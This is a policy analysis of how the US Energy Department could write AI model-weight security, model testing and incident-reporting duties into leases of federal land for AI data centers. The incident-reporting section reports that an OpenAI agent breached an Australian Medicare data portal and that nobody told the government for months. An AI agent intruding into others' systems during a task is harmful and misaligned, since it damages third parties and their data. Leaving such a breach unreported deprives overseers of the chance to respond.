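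Attackers can also tamper with equipment before it arrives, and IAPS lists cables, cooling and power systems among the targets. IFP wants intelligence agencies to help track shipments and screen devices on arrival. That seems more useful than a promise from the developer alone, because developers have no comparable means of detecting a foreign agency's tampering with a power supply.

### Duties on the model

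Model weights are easier to protect than most secrets because they are so big. A leading model fills terabytes of storage, so nobody can memorize it, and sending it out takes time, which is the reason for capping how fast data can leave. A link limited to one megabit a second would need about three months to carry a single terabyte. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely effective and cheap, while others thought they would do little except hinder legitimate work. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most.

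Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted during processing except inside a protected part of the hardware, drew far more agreement. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 report, notes that RAND strongly recommends it at SL4 and SL5 when available. RAND did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024.

A lease would have to define "weights" broadly. During a long training run, a company regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model from which it can resume after a failure. FAI points out that each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, so a clause covering only the finished model would leave these copies unprotected. A site lease can do little to stop people from revealing the methods that make models better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to these methods, but warns that someone can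 give one away in a brief conversation.

A lease that moved a tenant from SL2 to SL3 would stop many criminals and disloyal employees, even if it did not stop China's best hackers. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, also thinks weights are worth protecting, though he considers it reasonable to doubt that such measures are worthwhile against a determined state, since attackers need to succeed only once and may have enormous budgets. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, reportedly cost about a billion dollars.

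Testing is the main safety obligation, and it concerns the models more than the building. An AI company would give evaluators a model before using it on federal land or releasing it to the public. DOE wouldn't need its own laboratory because CAISI already tests models for the government. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the July 2025 AI Action Plan called for CAISI to work with developers to evaluate the national security risks of leading models. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI first signed agreements in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, and that CAISI has added three more companies. A lease could make this kind of cooperation a contractual duty.

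Whether the duty starts at first use or at release matters a good deal. Release is easy to date because the company announces it. But Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of the most advanced models to come increasingly from AI research inside the company and less from serving customers. A company might use such a model for months before releasing it, and a duty tied to release would not apply during that time. A duty tied to first use would apply earlier, but DOE would need the company's records to know when that use began, because an electricity meter doesn't show which model is running.

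A test also achieves little if a bad result has no consequences. The lease could require a company that gets a bad result to wait or to add protections before proceeding. Biden's order did not include this requirement.

Incident reporting is a lighter obligation by comparison, but a 2023 breach at OpenAI shows why it needs precise wording. According to IAPS, the breach was significant, but OpenAI did not notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, with no link to a foreign government. A clause covering "serious" incidents would have left that judgment with OpenAI. It would be better to list the events that must be reported, such as any unauthorized access to model weights, and set a deadline in hours or days. FAI notes that the industry has no common vocabulary for events like tampering with a checkpoint, so the drafter would have to define them.

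The list should also include harm that a model does to others. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age (2026), *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A reporting clause that covered only attacks on the data center would not have applied, because the agent was attacking someone else's system. If OpenAI was running the agent at a site whose lease had a broader clause, DOE could have learned of the breach and told Australia much sooner.

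### Letting inspectors and evaluators in

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven American systems for enforcing security in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Its strictest model for AI combines audits, in-person inspections, incident reports, whistleblower protections and penetration tests, in which government specialists try to break in.

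A landlord's ordinary right to enter could support the inspections. A penetration test needs much broader permission, because the testers may reach data belonging to the AI company and its customers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report, wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to run such tests every quarter. They would exploit undisclosed software flaws and attempt physical break-ins. They would start some tests with an employee's login, because a company that can keep outsiders out may still be defenseless against its own staff.

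Evaluators need to use the model, perhaps in a version without its usual safeguards, and can often do that from their own offices. A lease that gave DOE "access to the premises" would let an inspector see the cooling system but not test whether the model could help someone build a weapon. An evaluation clause therefore has to name the model, and the company that controls the model has to agree to it.

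Each additional person with access is another possible source of leaks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) address this problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank. The SL5 draft would require an escort for any visitor without top-tier vetting, presumably including government inspectors. DOE would also need people who understood what they were inspecting. Mitch and colleagues found that security regimes work less well when the body in charge lacks expertise or resources. A real estate office would have to borrow both from CAISI or the NSA.

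### Proposals for secure federal zones

IFP's plan for Special Compute Zones is broader than a normal lease because it would bind the builders, operators and users of a data center. IFP thought the security terms of Biden's order were too weak to protect the most important American AI technology. The plan names existing standards that companies should meet, including the Defense Department's top cybersecurity certification for contractors and FedRAMP High, the government's strictest baseline for cloud services that hold unclassified data.

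RAND places the first of those at SL3 and the second at SL4, whereas IFP wants protection from the most sophisticated attackers, which means SL5. IFP acknowledges the gap and proposes to fill it with direct federal help, including advice from the intelligence agencies and a dedicated team to attack the data centers and find their weaknesses. It cites the CHIPS and Science Act as a precedent for tying security to federal benefits. Under that law, the Commerce Department can require security reports from chipmakers and take back money if they break the conditions. The comparison is imperfect because the law offered companies large sums in cash, while DOE would be offering a site.

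Nevo proposes that the government own the secure facilities. DOE or the Defense Department would first pay for small pilot facilities that run trained models. In an emergency, these could also hold any model found too dangerous to keep elsewhere. Full-scale SL5 data centers would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. Private partners would operate them, much as contractors run the national laboratories. As the owner, the government could set rules without negotiating each one with a tenant. But taxpayers would bear costs that companies now bear at sites like Paducah.

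The security level a lease required would determine how many companies were interested. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends, but does not require, levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do. If Thiergart's guess is right, most of these companies were already working toward the level an SL3 lease would require, but none of them could provide SL5 across a commercial campus.

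Mitch and colleagues see the same tension between strictness and breadth in any arrangement that companies can decline, and companies can decline a lease. A law covering every developer of high-risk models could be stricter and broader, but at a greater cost to industry. Another weakness of a lease is that it is tied to a particular piece of land.

### Copied weights and training across several sites

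Developers rarely keep a model at one site. They may train it at one campus, test it at another and copy it to many more data centers to serve customers. RAND warns that thieves can take a model's weights from a less secure copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive.

A federal lease that secures one site does little to protect a model whose weights are also stored at many others. Suppose a company keeps copies at ten sites, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year. The chance of a theft from at least one site is 65 percent. If a strict federal lease made theft impossible at one site, the chance would fall only to 61 percent. These numbers are invented, and real sites share many of the same weaknesses, so their risks are not independent.

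Security duties seem much more worthwhile if the federal site holds the only copy of a model. That could be true of a new model before release, or of one that a company keeps for its own research. A foreign government might also want to steal these models most, because it can't pay to use them. Security duties in a site lease are therefore most useful for training and internal research, and least useful for a campus that runs a popular chatbot.

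Training is also spreading across multiple sites. IFP expects that 5-gigawatt clusters, the size of its proposed zones, will probably span several data centers. The SL5 draft, however, confines systems that handle the weights to an enclave in a single building and limits how much data can leave it. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted drives that someone carries by hand. Computers training one model at different sites have to keep exchanging updates, so Thiergart and colleagues concede that the rule may make such training infeasible. They suggest that some kinds of training could exchange updates once a day by courier, but call the idea speculative. They have also asked for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be made safe enough. If the links can't be, a company that wants to train across several states will have to do it somewhere with looser rules.

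Splitting training across sites also complicates safety duties. If a lease requires tests of every model "trained at the site", a company could do 5 percent of the training there and argue that the model was trained elsewhere. A drafter could close that loophole by covering any model whose weights were ever stored on the land, and by making the duty follow every copy. Biden's order arguably did something like this for security. But a company renting one campus might then have to accept federal conditions on its main products everywhere, which makes a private site more attractive. DOE also has no right to enter a private data center in Virginia to check how the company is treating a copy, unless the AI company gives permission.

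## How the Energy Department picks sites and developers

DOE would have to bargain for that permission, and it bargains best while several companies still want the same land, because once it settles on one developer it has no rival offer to fall back on. How DOE runs the competition for a site therefore affects which AI duties it can get into a lease and what it must give up in return.

### From solicitation to lease

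After choosing four sites in July 2025, DOE let the offices responsible for them run separate competitions. Its nuclear energy office handled Idaho, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) handled Savannah River, and the Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up old nuclear sites, handled Paducah. At Oak Ridge, the cleanup office shared the work with the office that oversees the national laboratory. An official who wanted to impose the same AI duties at all four sites would have had to persuade each office or have the Secretary of Energy instruct them.

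The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), for land at Oak Ridge, gives the clearest view of the procedure. DOE issued it on September 30, 2025, and revised it two weeks later. DOE treated the lease as a real estate transaction, so federal purchasing rules did not apply. It kept the right to reject every bid, cancel the competition or lease the land some other way.

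The next step was an industry day, when officials brief developers and answer questions. DOE held Oak Ridge's online on October 15. At Idaho's in September, officials stressed rapid construction and said DOE would not supply electricity, water or fiber connections, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. The firm's client summary includes nothing about protecting or testing AI models. An industry day would be a good time to raise such duties, because developers can object while DOE can still easily change the terms.

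Companies had until December 1 to submit proposals for Oak Ridge, at their own expense and on their best terms. DOE could drop companies at any point without telling them. It planned to rank the proposals and notify the strongest bidders that it was ready to negotiate. Each would then fill in a term sheet, a non-binding outline of the deal, to guide the drafting of the lease.

DOE hoped to finish negotiating within 90 days of the deadline, or by March 1, 2026. It also had to evaluate the proposals in that period, which left little time to work out unfamiliar terms about AI.

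Environmental review could further delay a final commitment. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before making major decisions. DOE could complete this review before signing a lease, or sign a lease conditional on the outcome. Under a conditional lease, the developer could apply for permits and draw up designs, but normally couldn't start building.

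### What earned credit at Oak Ridge

The Department of Energy said it would judge proposals on five factors. The table lists each factor's relative importance and the part of it most closely related to AI security or safety.

| Factor | What DOE would judge | Importance | Closest link to AI security or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project description | Technology, layout and land requested | Lowest, tied with the plan | Fit with DOE's goal of "secure and scalable infrastructure" |
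| Project plan | Seventeen items, from schedule to water use | Lowest, tied with the description | A security plan; a description of who would use the data center |
| Return to the government | Rent and other benefits offered for the land | Among the top two | None |
| Organization, experience and past performance | The team and its record on similar projects | Third | Willingness to meet the security requirements for building on the site |
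| Financial capability | Funding, accounts and ability to pay for eventual demolition | Among the top two | None |

DOE gave no percentages, but its ranking of the factors limits how much the security plan could count. Return to the government and finances together outweighed the other three factors, so those three shared less than half of the total. Of the three, organization ranked highest and the description and the project plan tied, so the project plan counted for less than a sixth of the total. If the project plan's seventeen items mattered equally, the security plan, as one of them, was worth less than 1 percent. The evaluators didn't have to score the items this way, since DOE promised only an "integrated and cumulative assessment". Even so, a bidder would have improved its chances more by raising its rent offer than by improving its security.

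A bad security plan could hurt a bid more than a good one could help it, because DOE could exclude any proposal that posed an unacceptable risk under any of the five factors. Bidders therefore had a reason to make their security acceptable, but very little reason to go further.

The security plan had to address "cyber, physical, supply chain, and other security risks associated with the Project". That wording could cover theft of model weights, but a site developer might reasonably regard its project as a set of buildings and leave protecting the weights to its customers. DOE expected to use existing standards to refine the plan after selecting a developer. FAI found that the most widely used of those standards were not designed for AI training.

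DOE offered no credit for AI safety obligations, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or reporting what they did. The evaluation criteria mention safety only in relation to accidents to workers. DOE also listed four policy considerations that could influence its choice among bids: pairing data centers with new power, spreading projects geographically, using domestic suppliers and supporting the site's own mission. None of these concerned the behavior of AI models, though using domestic suppliers might reduce the risk of tampered hardware.

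In the project plan, bidders had to describe who would use the data center and for how long, and what they would do if a planned customer left. DOE apparently wanted to know whether the project would have enough revenue, but the answers could also have helped it attach duties to the right company. A useful answer might well have named the AI company, and DOE could then have asked that company about its model weights and testing before choosing a developer. Biden's order had gone further by requiring bidders to describe the AI training they expected at the site. The nearest equivalent at Oak Ridge was a question about how bidders would get the most AI work out of a given amount of power and cooling.

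DOE treated foreign influence much more strictly. Only companies organized in the United States, with majority domestic ownership and control, could bid. They had to disclose foreign connections for themselves and every other participant in the project. DOE reviewed those connections separately from the proposal's technical merit. It could require bidders to exclude a particular person or company, and bidders could not appeal.

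A similar entry test would work better for AI security than extra points, because a bidder can make up for lost points by offering more rent but would be excluded for failing the test, whatever rent it offered. DOE could, for example, have considered only developers that promised to admit no AI company below Security Level 3. It would first have had to decide who would certify the level, and it would probably have received fewer bids.

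### Results at the four sites

By early December 2026, DOE had announced developers for two of the four sites.

| Site | Proposals due | Result | Planned data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | November 7, 2025 | No announced selection found | None announced |
| Oak Ridge | December 1, 2025 | DOE turned down the proposals for now | None |
| Savannah River | December 5, 2025 | NNSA chose Amentum to negotiate on July 20, 2026 | 1 gigawatt |
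| Paducah | January 30, 2026 | DOE announced Brookfield and NextEra on July 29, 2026 | 1.8 gigawatts |

DOE offered more land in Idaho than at any other site, but that offer has had the least visible result. DOE had identified about 44,000 acres there for AI projects, according to its *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*. That is enough for fifty campuses the size of the one in Abilene. After the industry day, Hogan Lovells put the figure at up to 100,000 acres, so officials may have been willing to consider land beyond what they had already identified.

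DOE planned to announce its selections on December 19, 2025, six weeks after the deadline, according to a client alert from Holland & Knight. It does not appear to have announced any in the year since. At the end of July 2026, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News described DOE's projects at Paducah, Portsmouth and Savannah River but did not mention one in Idaho. DOE could still be negotiating in private.

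The competition may still be open. DOE said it would accept later applications on a rolling basis, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

The terms of the offer may help explain the delay. A developer in Idaho had to find its own power, buy water rights on the open market and arrange its own network connections. DOE also favored projects that included new nuclear generation, which would take longer to build than the data center. Paducah, by contrast, already had transmission lines and a water supply.

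**Oak Ridge.** DOE offered 245 acres in two areas, a little over a quarter of Abilene's land. The first was 95 acres beside the national laboratory, including some wetlands. The second was up to 150 acres where the government had enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs. About 83 of those acres were in the footprint of the old K-25 plant, now part of a national historical park. Anyone building there would have needed consent from the parties to a preservation agreement, and DOE presumed that the new buildings would have to convey the scale of the demolished plant.

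Companies submitted proposals before the deadline. In August 2026, a DOE spokesman told Pounds that the department was turning them down for now to focus on completing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth in Ohio. He also said DOE had not decided whether to allow large data centers at Oak Ridge in the future, so another competition is possible. The small plots and the historical restrictions may have made the site less attractive, but DOE has not cited either as a reason.

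**Savannah River.** Seven and a half months after proposals were due, NNSA (2026) chose Amentum for negotiations on a phased lease. The plan calls for a 1-gigawatt data center and about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear power.

NNSA stressed that choosing a company for negotiations was not a final lease award. The project still needed permits, other federal approvals and "safety and security evaluations". Because the site handles nuclear weapons material, that phrase probably refers to the site rather than to AI models. The announcement named no AI company, but NNSA could still use the security evaluation to ask how Amentum's future customers would protect their model weights.

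When DOE invited offers for its Paducah site in November 2025, it said it would compare them on technological readiness, financial viability, and plans for regulation and permitting, but it did not list AI security or safety (Department of Energy, *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, 2025). Six months after the deadline, DOE announced that it had selected Brookfield for the data center campus and NextEra for the power supply.

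The $100 billion-plus project is due for completion in 2031, and the Department of Energy (DOE) expects it to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. After the July announcement, DOE was still working toward signing the lease in late August, according to Pounds, and Kentucky's utility regulator had yet to approve the agreement for electric service.

### Los Alamos and Sandia

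News reports have also linked AI data centers to Los Alamos and Sandia, the two nuclear weapons laboratories in New Mexico. Neither was among the four sites DOE chose, and the department does not appear to have selected a private developer for either.

The work the laboratories have announced is AI research. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, reported that they would lead 13 projects in a $5 billion DOE program that uses AI to speed up science. The subjects include fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. When a laboratory runs such work on the government's own computers, DOE can set the security rules directly, without a lease. Leasing part of the laboratory's land to a private data center would raise the same problems as leasing land at Paducah.

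### Local support and opposition

DOE has had more visible local backing at Paducah than at Oak Ridge. In the July announcement, Andy Barr, a Kentucky congressman, said that local and state officials strongly supported the investment and that he had personally lobbied the Secretary of Energy for it. The city's electric utility joined as a community partner. However, the announcement came from the project's sponsors, so it was unlikely to include criticism, and public support at this stage doesn't determine what regulators will decide about the electricity.

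Anderson and Roane counties, which surround Oak Ridge, adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers in 2026. According to Pounds, critics worried about electricity, water, the environment and the effects on local consumers. The moratoriums do not apply inside the city of Oak Ridge, which has its own planning rules, so they could not have stopped the projects proposed for DOE's two areas, both of which are in the city. DOE had also told bidders that local zoning did not bind federal property beside the laboratory, although it expected a project at the old enrichment plant to follow the city's industrial zoning. DOE did not cite local opposition when it turned the proposals down.

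Similar disputes have arisen around the other two sites. Developers are planning twelve projects in the Savannah River basin, six of them very large (Van Brimmer, 2026, *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border*). The power plants that supply them will draw water from the river, and people in the region worry about the combined effect. In eastern Idaho, Pocatello officials rejected a private data center in May 2026 because the developer had not shown that it wouldn't harm health or safety (Hatch, 2026, *Pocatello rejected a data center in May. This week, it might reconsider*). The developer appealed. That project was not on DOE land, but a developer at the Idaho laboratory could face the same concerns when it tries to buy water or connect to the grid.

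DOE asked Oak Ridge bidders to describe their local outreach and assess the risks local sentiment posed to the project. Such outreach is unlikely to create much pressure for AI security and safety duties, because the objections reported around these sites concern water, electricity and health. A town that wins cheaper power or a quieter cooling system has little reason to demand better protection of model weights as well. If DOE wants AI duties in a lease, it will probably have to ask for them itself.

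### When to add a condition

The easiest time to add an AI duty is before companies submit their bids. DOE can do this by publishing an amendment, as it did for other reasons at Oak Ridge. Every bidder then faces the same duty and can plan its buildings, budget and customer contracts around it.

Competition also discourages companies from exaggerating the cost of a security duty. Suppose the duty would cost any developer $20 million. A bidder that cut its rent offer by $50 million to cover it would risk losing to one that cut its offer by $20 million. DOE could also ask each bidder for two rent offers, one with the duty and one without, and decide whether the protection was worth the difference. If DOE adds the duty after picking a winner, the company can claim it will cost $50 million, and DOE will have no competing offers to check that claim against.

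A condition added late can also disrupt other agreements. The term sheet at Oak Ridge was supposed to reflect the company's proposal, so adding a duty missing from the proposal would have reopened negotiations. At Paducah, the utilities and NextEra have planned the power supply around a campus of a particular size. A new rule on guards would hardly affect them, but a rule restricting network connections could drive away customers, shrink the campus and leave too little demand for the planned power plants.

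Ending negotiations becomes harder for DOE too. Almost nine months passed between the Paducah solicitation and the announcement of a developer. If DOE broke off talks with Brookfield over an AI duty, it might need most of another year to replace the company, after telling the public to expect thousands of jobs. Brookfield would know this when deciding how firmly to resist the duty.

DOE would still have some bargaining power after selecting a developer. Under the Oak Ridge terms, it could end negotiations whenever it judged that they were going badly, and it did not have to grant anyone a lease. The developer would also have spent money on its proposal and would lose time by starting again elsewhere. Security duties would be easier to add than model testing. DOE told bidders to expect changes to their security plans, so it could present protection for model weights as one of those changes,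 but the evaluation factors gave bidders no reason to expect model testing.

The best argument for waiting is that DOE may not know which AI company will use the site. A bidder that doesn't have a customer yet can't say how its future customer will store model weights or test models. If DOE demanded full details at the start, it might exclude good developers or get promises that meant little.

DOE could handle this by stating the duty in the solicitation and settling the details later. It could bar any AI company from using the campus until the company accepts a plan for protecting its model weights and an agreement to test its models. Developers could then factor the restriction into their bids and warn potential customers about it, while DOE and the eventual customer worked out the plan. DOE already takes this approach to the developer's own security plan.

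DOE has missed the easiest opportunity to add terms at Paducah and Savannah River, though it could still raise new ones before signing. It has more freedom in Idaho if it is still accepting applications, and at Oak Ridge if it holds a new competition.

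## What the lease terms say and what could be added

If DOE negotiates an AI duty with a developer, it still needs a law that allows the duty and a lease clause that states it. The law gives DOE broad discretion, but the terms it has published so far cover wetlands, wages and foreign investors in detail and include nothing on protecting or testing AI models.

### The law behind the lease

Two statutes let the Department of Energy (DOE) lease its land. The first is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which DOE relied on in the Oak Ridge request for proposals. Section 161g of that act gives DOE a general power to lease property. Congress added the second power in the 1990s by amending the DOE Organization Act, to help DOE find new uses for sites it was closing or reorganizing. DOE also has a regulation, 10 CFR Part 770, on selling or leasing land at its defense nuclear sites for economic development.

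| Law | Terms DOE can set | Length | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, section 161g | No list of permitted or forbidden terms | No limit | No minimum |
| DOE Organization Act, section 646 | Whatever the Secretary considers appropriate to promote national security or the public interest | Up to 10 years, or longer through a renewal option | Can be below market value, in cash or in kind |
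| 10 CFR Part 770 | Mostly procedure; a tenant can ask DOE to cover claims over old contamination | No limit of its own | Normally market value, with some exceptions |

The DOE Organization Act's ten-year limit on leases may explain why DOE chose the Atomic Energy Act instead. DOE told Oak Ridge bidders to expect a term of 20 to 30 years plus renewals, according to a summary of the *Request for Proposals* and its attachments by the contract-tracking site Sweetspot. A bank lending billions of dollars for a campus would be uneasy about a ten-year lease, even with an option to renew. The DOE Organization Act also covers only land that the government acquired and that DOE doesn't currently need, whereas much of the Idaho site is public land that the government never had to buy. If the land is on the Superfund list of contaminated sites, the Act also requires the Environmental Protection Agency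 to agree to the lease.

For AI duties, though, the DOE Organization Act has more useful wording because it refers to promoting national security. Protecting model weights from foreign spies clearly does that, and testing models for dangerous abilities arguably does too. Section 161g has no such phrase, which leaves DOE very free to negotiate but would give its lawyers less to cite if a tenant argued that testing AI models has nothing to do with leasing land at a nuclear site. No court appears to have ruled on that argument, and a company that had signed the lease voluntarily would be poorly placed to make it.

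Offering cheaper rent in exchange for an AI duty could also conflict with the rules on price. DOE told Oak Ridge bidders that they could offer contributions in kind, such as computing time for its researchers, where the law allowed. But some developers may also want a DOE loan, which can cover up to 80 percent of a project's eligible costs. Congress restricted these loans for projects that rely on other federal support. It exempted projects on leased federal land, but only if the tenant pays fair market value, entirely in cash, into the Treasury.

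A developer that got a discount for giving the government access to its customers' models might therefore lose its loan. DOE could reduce this risk by charging full rent and writing the AI duty as a condition on how the tenant uses the land.

### Who can use the site, and for what

Section 3 of the Oak Ridge request contains DOE's general requirements for a lease. The most useful one for placing security and safety duties on AI companies would bar the tenant from subleasing the land or transferring its lease without DOE's prior written approval, which DOE could withhold "for any justifiable reason". If an AI company wanted to sublease a building, DOE could ask how the company protected its model weights and refuse if the answer was poor.

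However, an AI company doesn't need a sublease to use a data center. It can buy computing time from the site developer under a service contract, which gives it no rights in the land, so DOE might have no chance to approve or refuse the deal. To control access to the computers, DOE would need to require its consent before any outside company trained or ran AI models there, whatever kind of contract the company had.

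DOE also weakened its position in its answers to bidders. According to Sweetspot's summary, it told them it would not restrict future tenants, except for foreign entities. A developer could quote that answer if DOE later rejected an American AI company over its security or testing. DOE could reasonably reply that the approval clause has no such limit, but it would do better to correct the answer before anyone signs.

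The tenant could use the land only for purposes DOE expressly permitted in the lease. DOE could therefore add a safety obligation simply by permitting the tenant to run AI models that government evaluators have already tested, rather than to "operate an AI data center". Running an untested model would then be an unauthorized use of the land, as opening a chemical plant there would be.

DOE also banned a few uses, including anything that would endanger the project's workers, the community or the government's staff, and anything that would harm the security of the site. It gave "security and operational incompatibility" as the reason, which suggests that it was thinking of the neighboring laboratory. A tenant would therefore have a good case that the bans don't cover an AI model capable of helping a hacker in another country. DOE would do better to write a specific rule for dangerous models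 than to try to stretch these bans to cover them.

### Inspections and security

DOE kept the right to enter the land at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency, without compensating the tenant for the disruption. The purpose of the visit had to be consistent with the tenant's permitted use. An inspector could use this right to look at doors, guards and cables, but would find it much harder to demand access logs or a working copy of a model, because the clause covers entry to "the Property" and leaves out computer systems.

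The tenant's fence must not keep DOE from entering without notice in an emergency, and this rule could cause a security problem. At a data center built to SL5, every visitor without top-tier vetting would need an escort, and guards would have to verify the identity of anyone claiming to be a DOE official. The lease should therefore include a procedure for identifying and escorting inspectors, which the two sides can practice in advance.

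DOE's security requirements in section 3 cover "development and construction", so on their own they might lapse when the data center opens. The security plan that each bidder had to submit gives DOE more lasting control. DOE said it would review and monitor security throughout the lease. It could require further protections or changes to the plan if it found a new risk, and terminate the lease if the tenant couldn't reduce a significant risk enough.

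This is a strong power over a 30-year lease. If someone discovered a new way to steal model weights in year eight, DOE could ask for a defense against it without renegotiating the rent or any other term. But DOE planned to base the security plan on "the security needs of the site" as well as on the tenant's own activities. A tenant could cite that phrase to argue that the plan leaves out its customers' weights. A sentence in the lease stating that the plan covers model weights would rule out that argument.

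The tenant would also have to provide most of its own physical protection. DOE had advertised "secure locations" in April 2025, but at Oak Ridge this mostly meant land near a secure site. DOE told bidders that neither area had security protocols or access restrictions of its own. The area next to the laboratory is outside its fence and has a state highway running through it. The other is next to a history museum that has visitors every day.

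### DOE's right to add requirements

DOE reserved the right to impose "any and all requirements necessary or desired" on the lease, but only to bring it into line with laws, regulations and DOE policies. The clause therefore doesn't let DOE add AI duties whenever it likes, and DOE cited no law or policy that requires its tenants to protect model weights or test AI models.

The Secretary of Energy could fill this gap with a department-wide policy on AI at leased sites, which would cover all four sites at once. The policy would have the most effect on leases that DOE hasn't signed yet. DOE could apply it to a signed lease only if that lease repeated the reserved right, and a developer about to borrow billions would probably resist promising to obey any policy that a future Secretary might write.

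### Ending the lease

DOE left the grounds for termination to the lease and attached a draft lease for the 95 acres beside the laboratory. According to Sweetspot's summary, the draft would let DOE end the lease because of a national emergency or a change in the laboratory's mission. The tenant would be liable for injuries and property damage and would have to insure the buildings. The draft also covers DOE's rights of entry and security, and transfers and mortgages of the lease. DOE had not yet filled in the rent.

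The grounds in that summary mostly protect the government's own plans for the land. They would be poorly suited to a tenant that had let someone steal a model, because a single theft would not count as a national emergency. If DOE wants to act on security or safety failures, it should define them in the lease and provide remedies milder than eviction for most cases.

DOE was far more specific about the condition of the land. When the lease ended, the tenant would have to demolish whatever DOE told it to and restore the land to its original condition, all at its own expense. Before building, it would have to survey the plants, wildlife, soil and water as a baseline for the restoration. DOE would require a bond to pay for the demolition. It said that monitoring of the restored land typically lasts more than five years. DOE could instead keep the buildings without paying for them.

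The terms include no equivalent rule for data. A data center that closes may contain thousands of storage drives, some with copies of model weights, and a tenant in financial trouble might sell the equipment in a hurry. Requiring the tenant to erase or destroy the drives, with a DOE witness present, would cost very little compared with demolishing a campus.

### The clauses DOE might make mandatory

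Appendix C of the Oak Ridge request contains clauses that DOE might require, depending on the deal. They cover interference with DOE's work, kickbacks, construction wages, restoration, wildlife, historic objects and foreign influence. None deals with what AI models can do, but DOE could borrow several of their methods.

Under the clause on historic objects, a tenant that discovers something such as a grave or an old campsite must notify DOE as soon as possible, protect the area and wait for DOE's approval before continuing. The terms set no equally clear duty to report the theft of an AI model, but a clause on AI incidents could work the same way. If an AI company found that someone had copied its model's weights, it would tell DOE, preserve the logs and keep the affected system offline until DOE agreed that it could restart.

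The kickback clause requires the tenant to report suspected violations in writing and cooperate with investigators. The tenant must also include most of the clause in all its subcontracts, so DOE accepts flow-down clauses in principle. But DOE defined a subcontract as a contract under which the tenant obtains supplies, equipment or services. An AI clause with the same wording would cover a firm that supplies cooling pumps but not a company that trains models at the site, because that company would be the tenant's customer.

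In the section on construction wages, DOE also reminds tenants that false statements to the government can be a crime. The same warning could be useful for duties that an inspector can't easily check. For example, a senior executive who has to sign a list of models under threat of prosecution has a good reason to ask whether an engineer left an awkward one off.

### The foreign-influence rules

DOE's most demanding security terms concern foreign ownership and control. To bid at Oak Ridge, a company had to be organized under American law, be mostly American-owned and American-controlled, and have premises in the United States. DOE would not consider offers from foreign people or organizations.

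DOE also banned any "entity of concern" from taking part in the project. The term comes from the CHIPS and Science Act and covers companies and people on any of four federal lists. Two name companies linked to the Chinese military. The others are the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organizations, and a list under the Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act. The Secretary of Energy can also designate others who pose an unmanageable threat to national security or might steal American intellectual property. By submitting a proposal, a bidder certified that no participant in its project was an entity of concern.

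Each participant had to disclose its foreign connections, except national laboratories and American government bodies. Universities had to answer fewer questions. If a change made a disclosure inaccurate at any point during the lease, the tenant would have 15 business days after learning of the change to send a correction.

For some changes, DOE wanted to know in advance. The tenant would have to give notice of:

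- a change in ownership or control that increased the stake of a foreign country of concern
- a new parent company, subsidiary or joint venture based in or funded by such a country, or any other new foreign business entity with those ties
- a new contract, debt or other financial obligation to an organization with those ties
- a new investment from a fund whose leaders had connections to such a country
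- a license or sale that would send technology related to the project there
- any change to the board of directors of the tenant or its partners
- certain changes in equipment, including drones with parts from such a country, equipment running code written there, and internet-connected devices made there
- access to the project's equipment, in person or remotely, by an organization from such a country

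DOE would keep reviewing these connections during the lease and could share what it learned with other agencies. If it found a risk, it could require the tenant to remove a person or company from the project. If removal didn't reduce a significant risk enough, DOE could terminate the lease. The tenant could not appeal a decision DOE made in a review.

These rules would help protect model weights from some threats. A foreign government that couldn't break into a data center might try to buy a share of it, lend it money or sell it compromised equipment, and DOE could learn of each attempt from the notices. The rules would do little against a hacker who had no business relationship with the tenant, or an American employee who took a bribe. They also don't address whether an American company's model is safe.

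It is unclear whether the rules would cover an AI company that arrived after the lease began. DOE applied them to "Project participants", "team members" and "Project partners", terms that don't clearly include customers. A company that planned from the start to train its models on the campus might well count as a participant, but one that rented a few thousand chips in the tenth year might not. DOE said its restrictions on foreign ownership would apply to tenants, so it probably wanted broad coverage. DOE should name AI companies explicitly.

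The foreign-influence rules are good evidence that some developers would accept continuing security duties. DOE asked for decades of disclosures and the power to end the lease without appeal, and companies still submitted proposals. They may be less willing to accept an AI duty, because most large American developers can satisfy an ownership test without changing how they work, while protecting model weights from theft would cost them or their customers money every year.

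### Why the terms leave out AI models

The Oak Ridge request contains no rule on protecting model weights, testing AI models or reporting AI incidents. DOE said only that the final lease would define the tenant's notices and reports. DOE could still add all three duties to that lease, and the security plan could cover model weights if DOE interpreted it broadly. But nothing in the request gave bidders a reason to budget for any of these duties.

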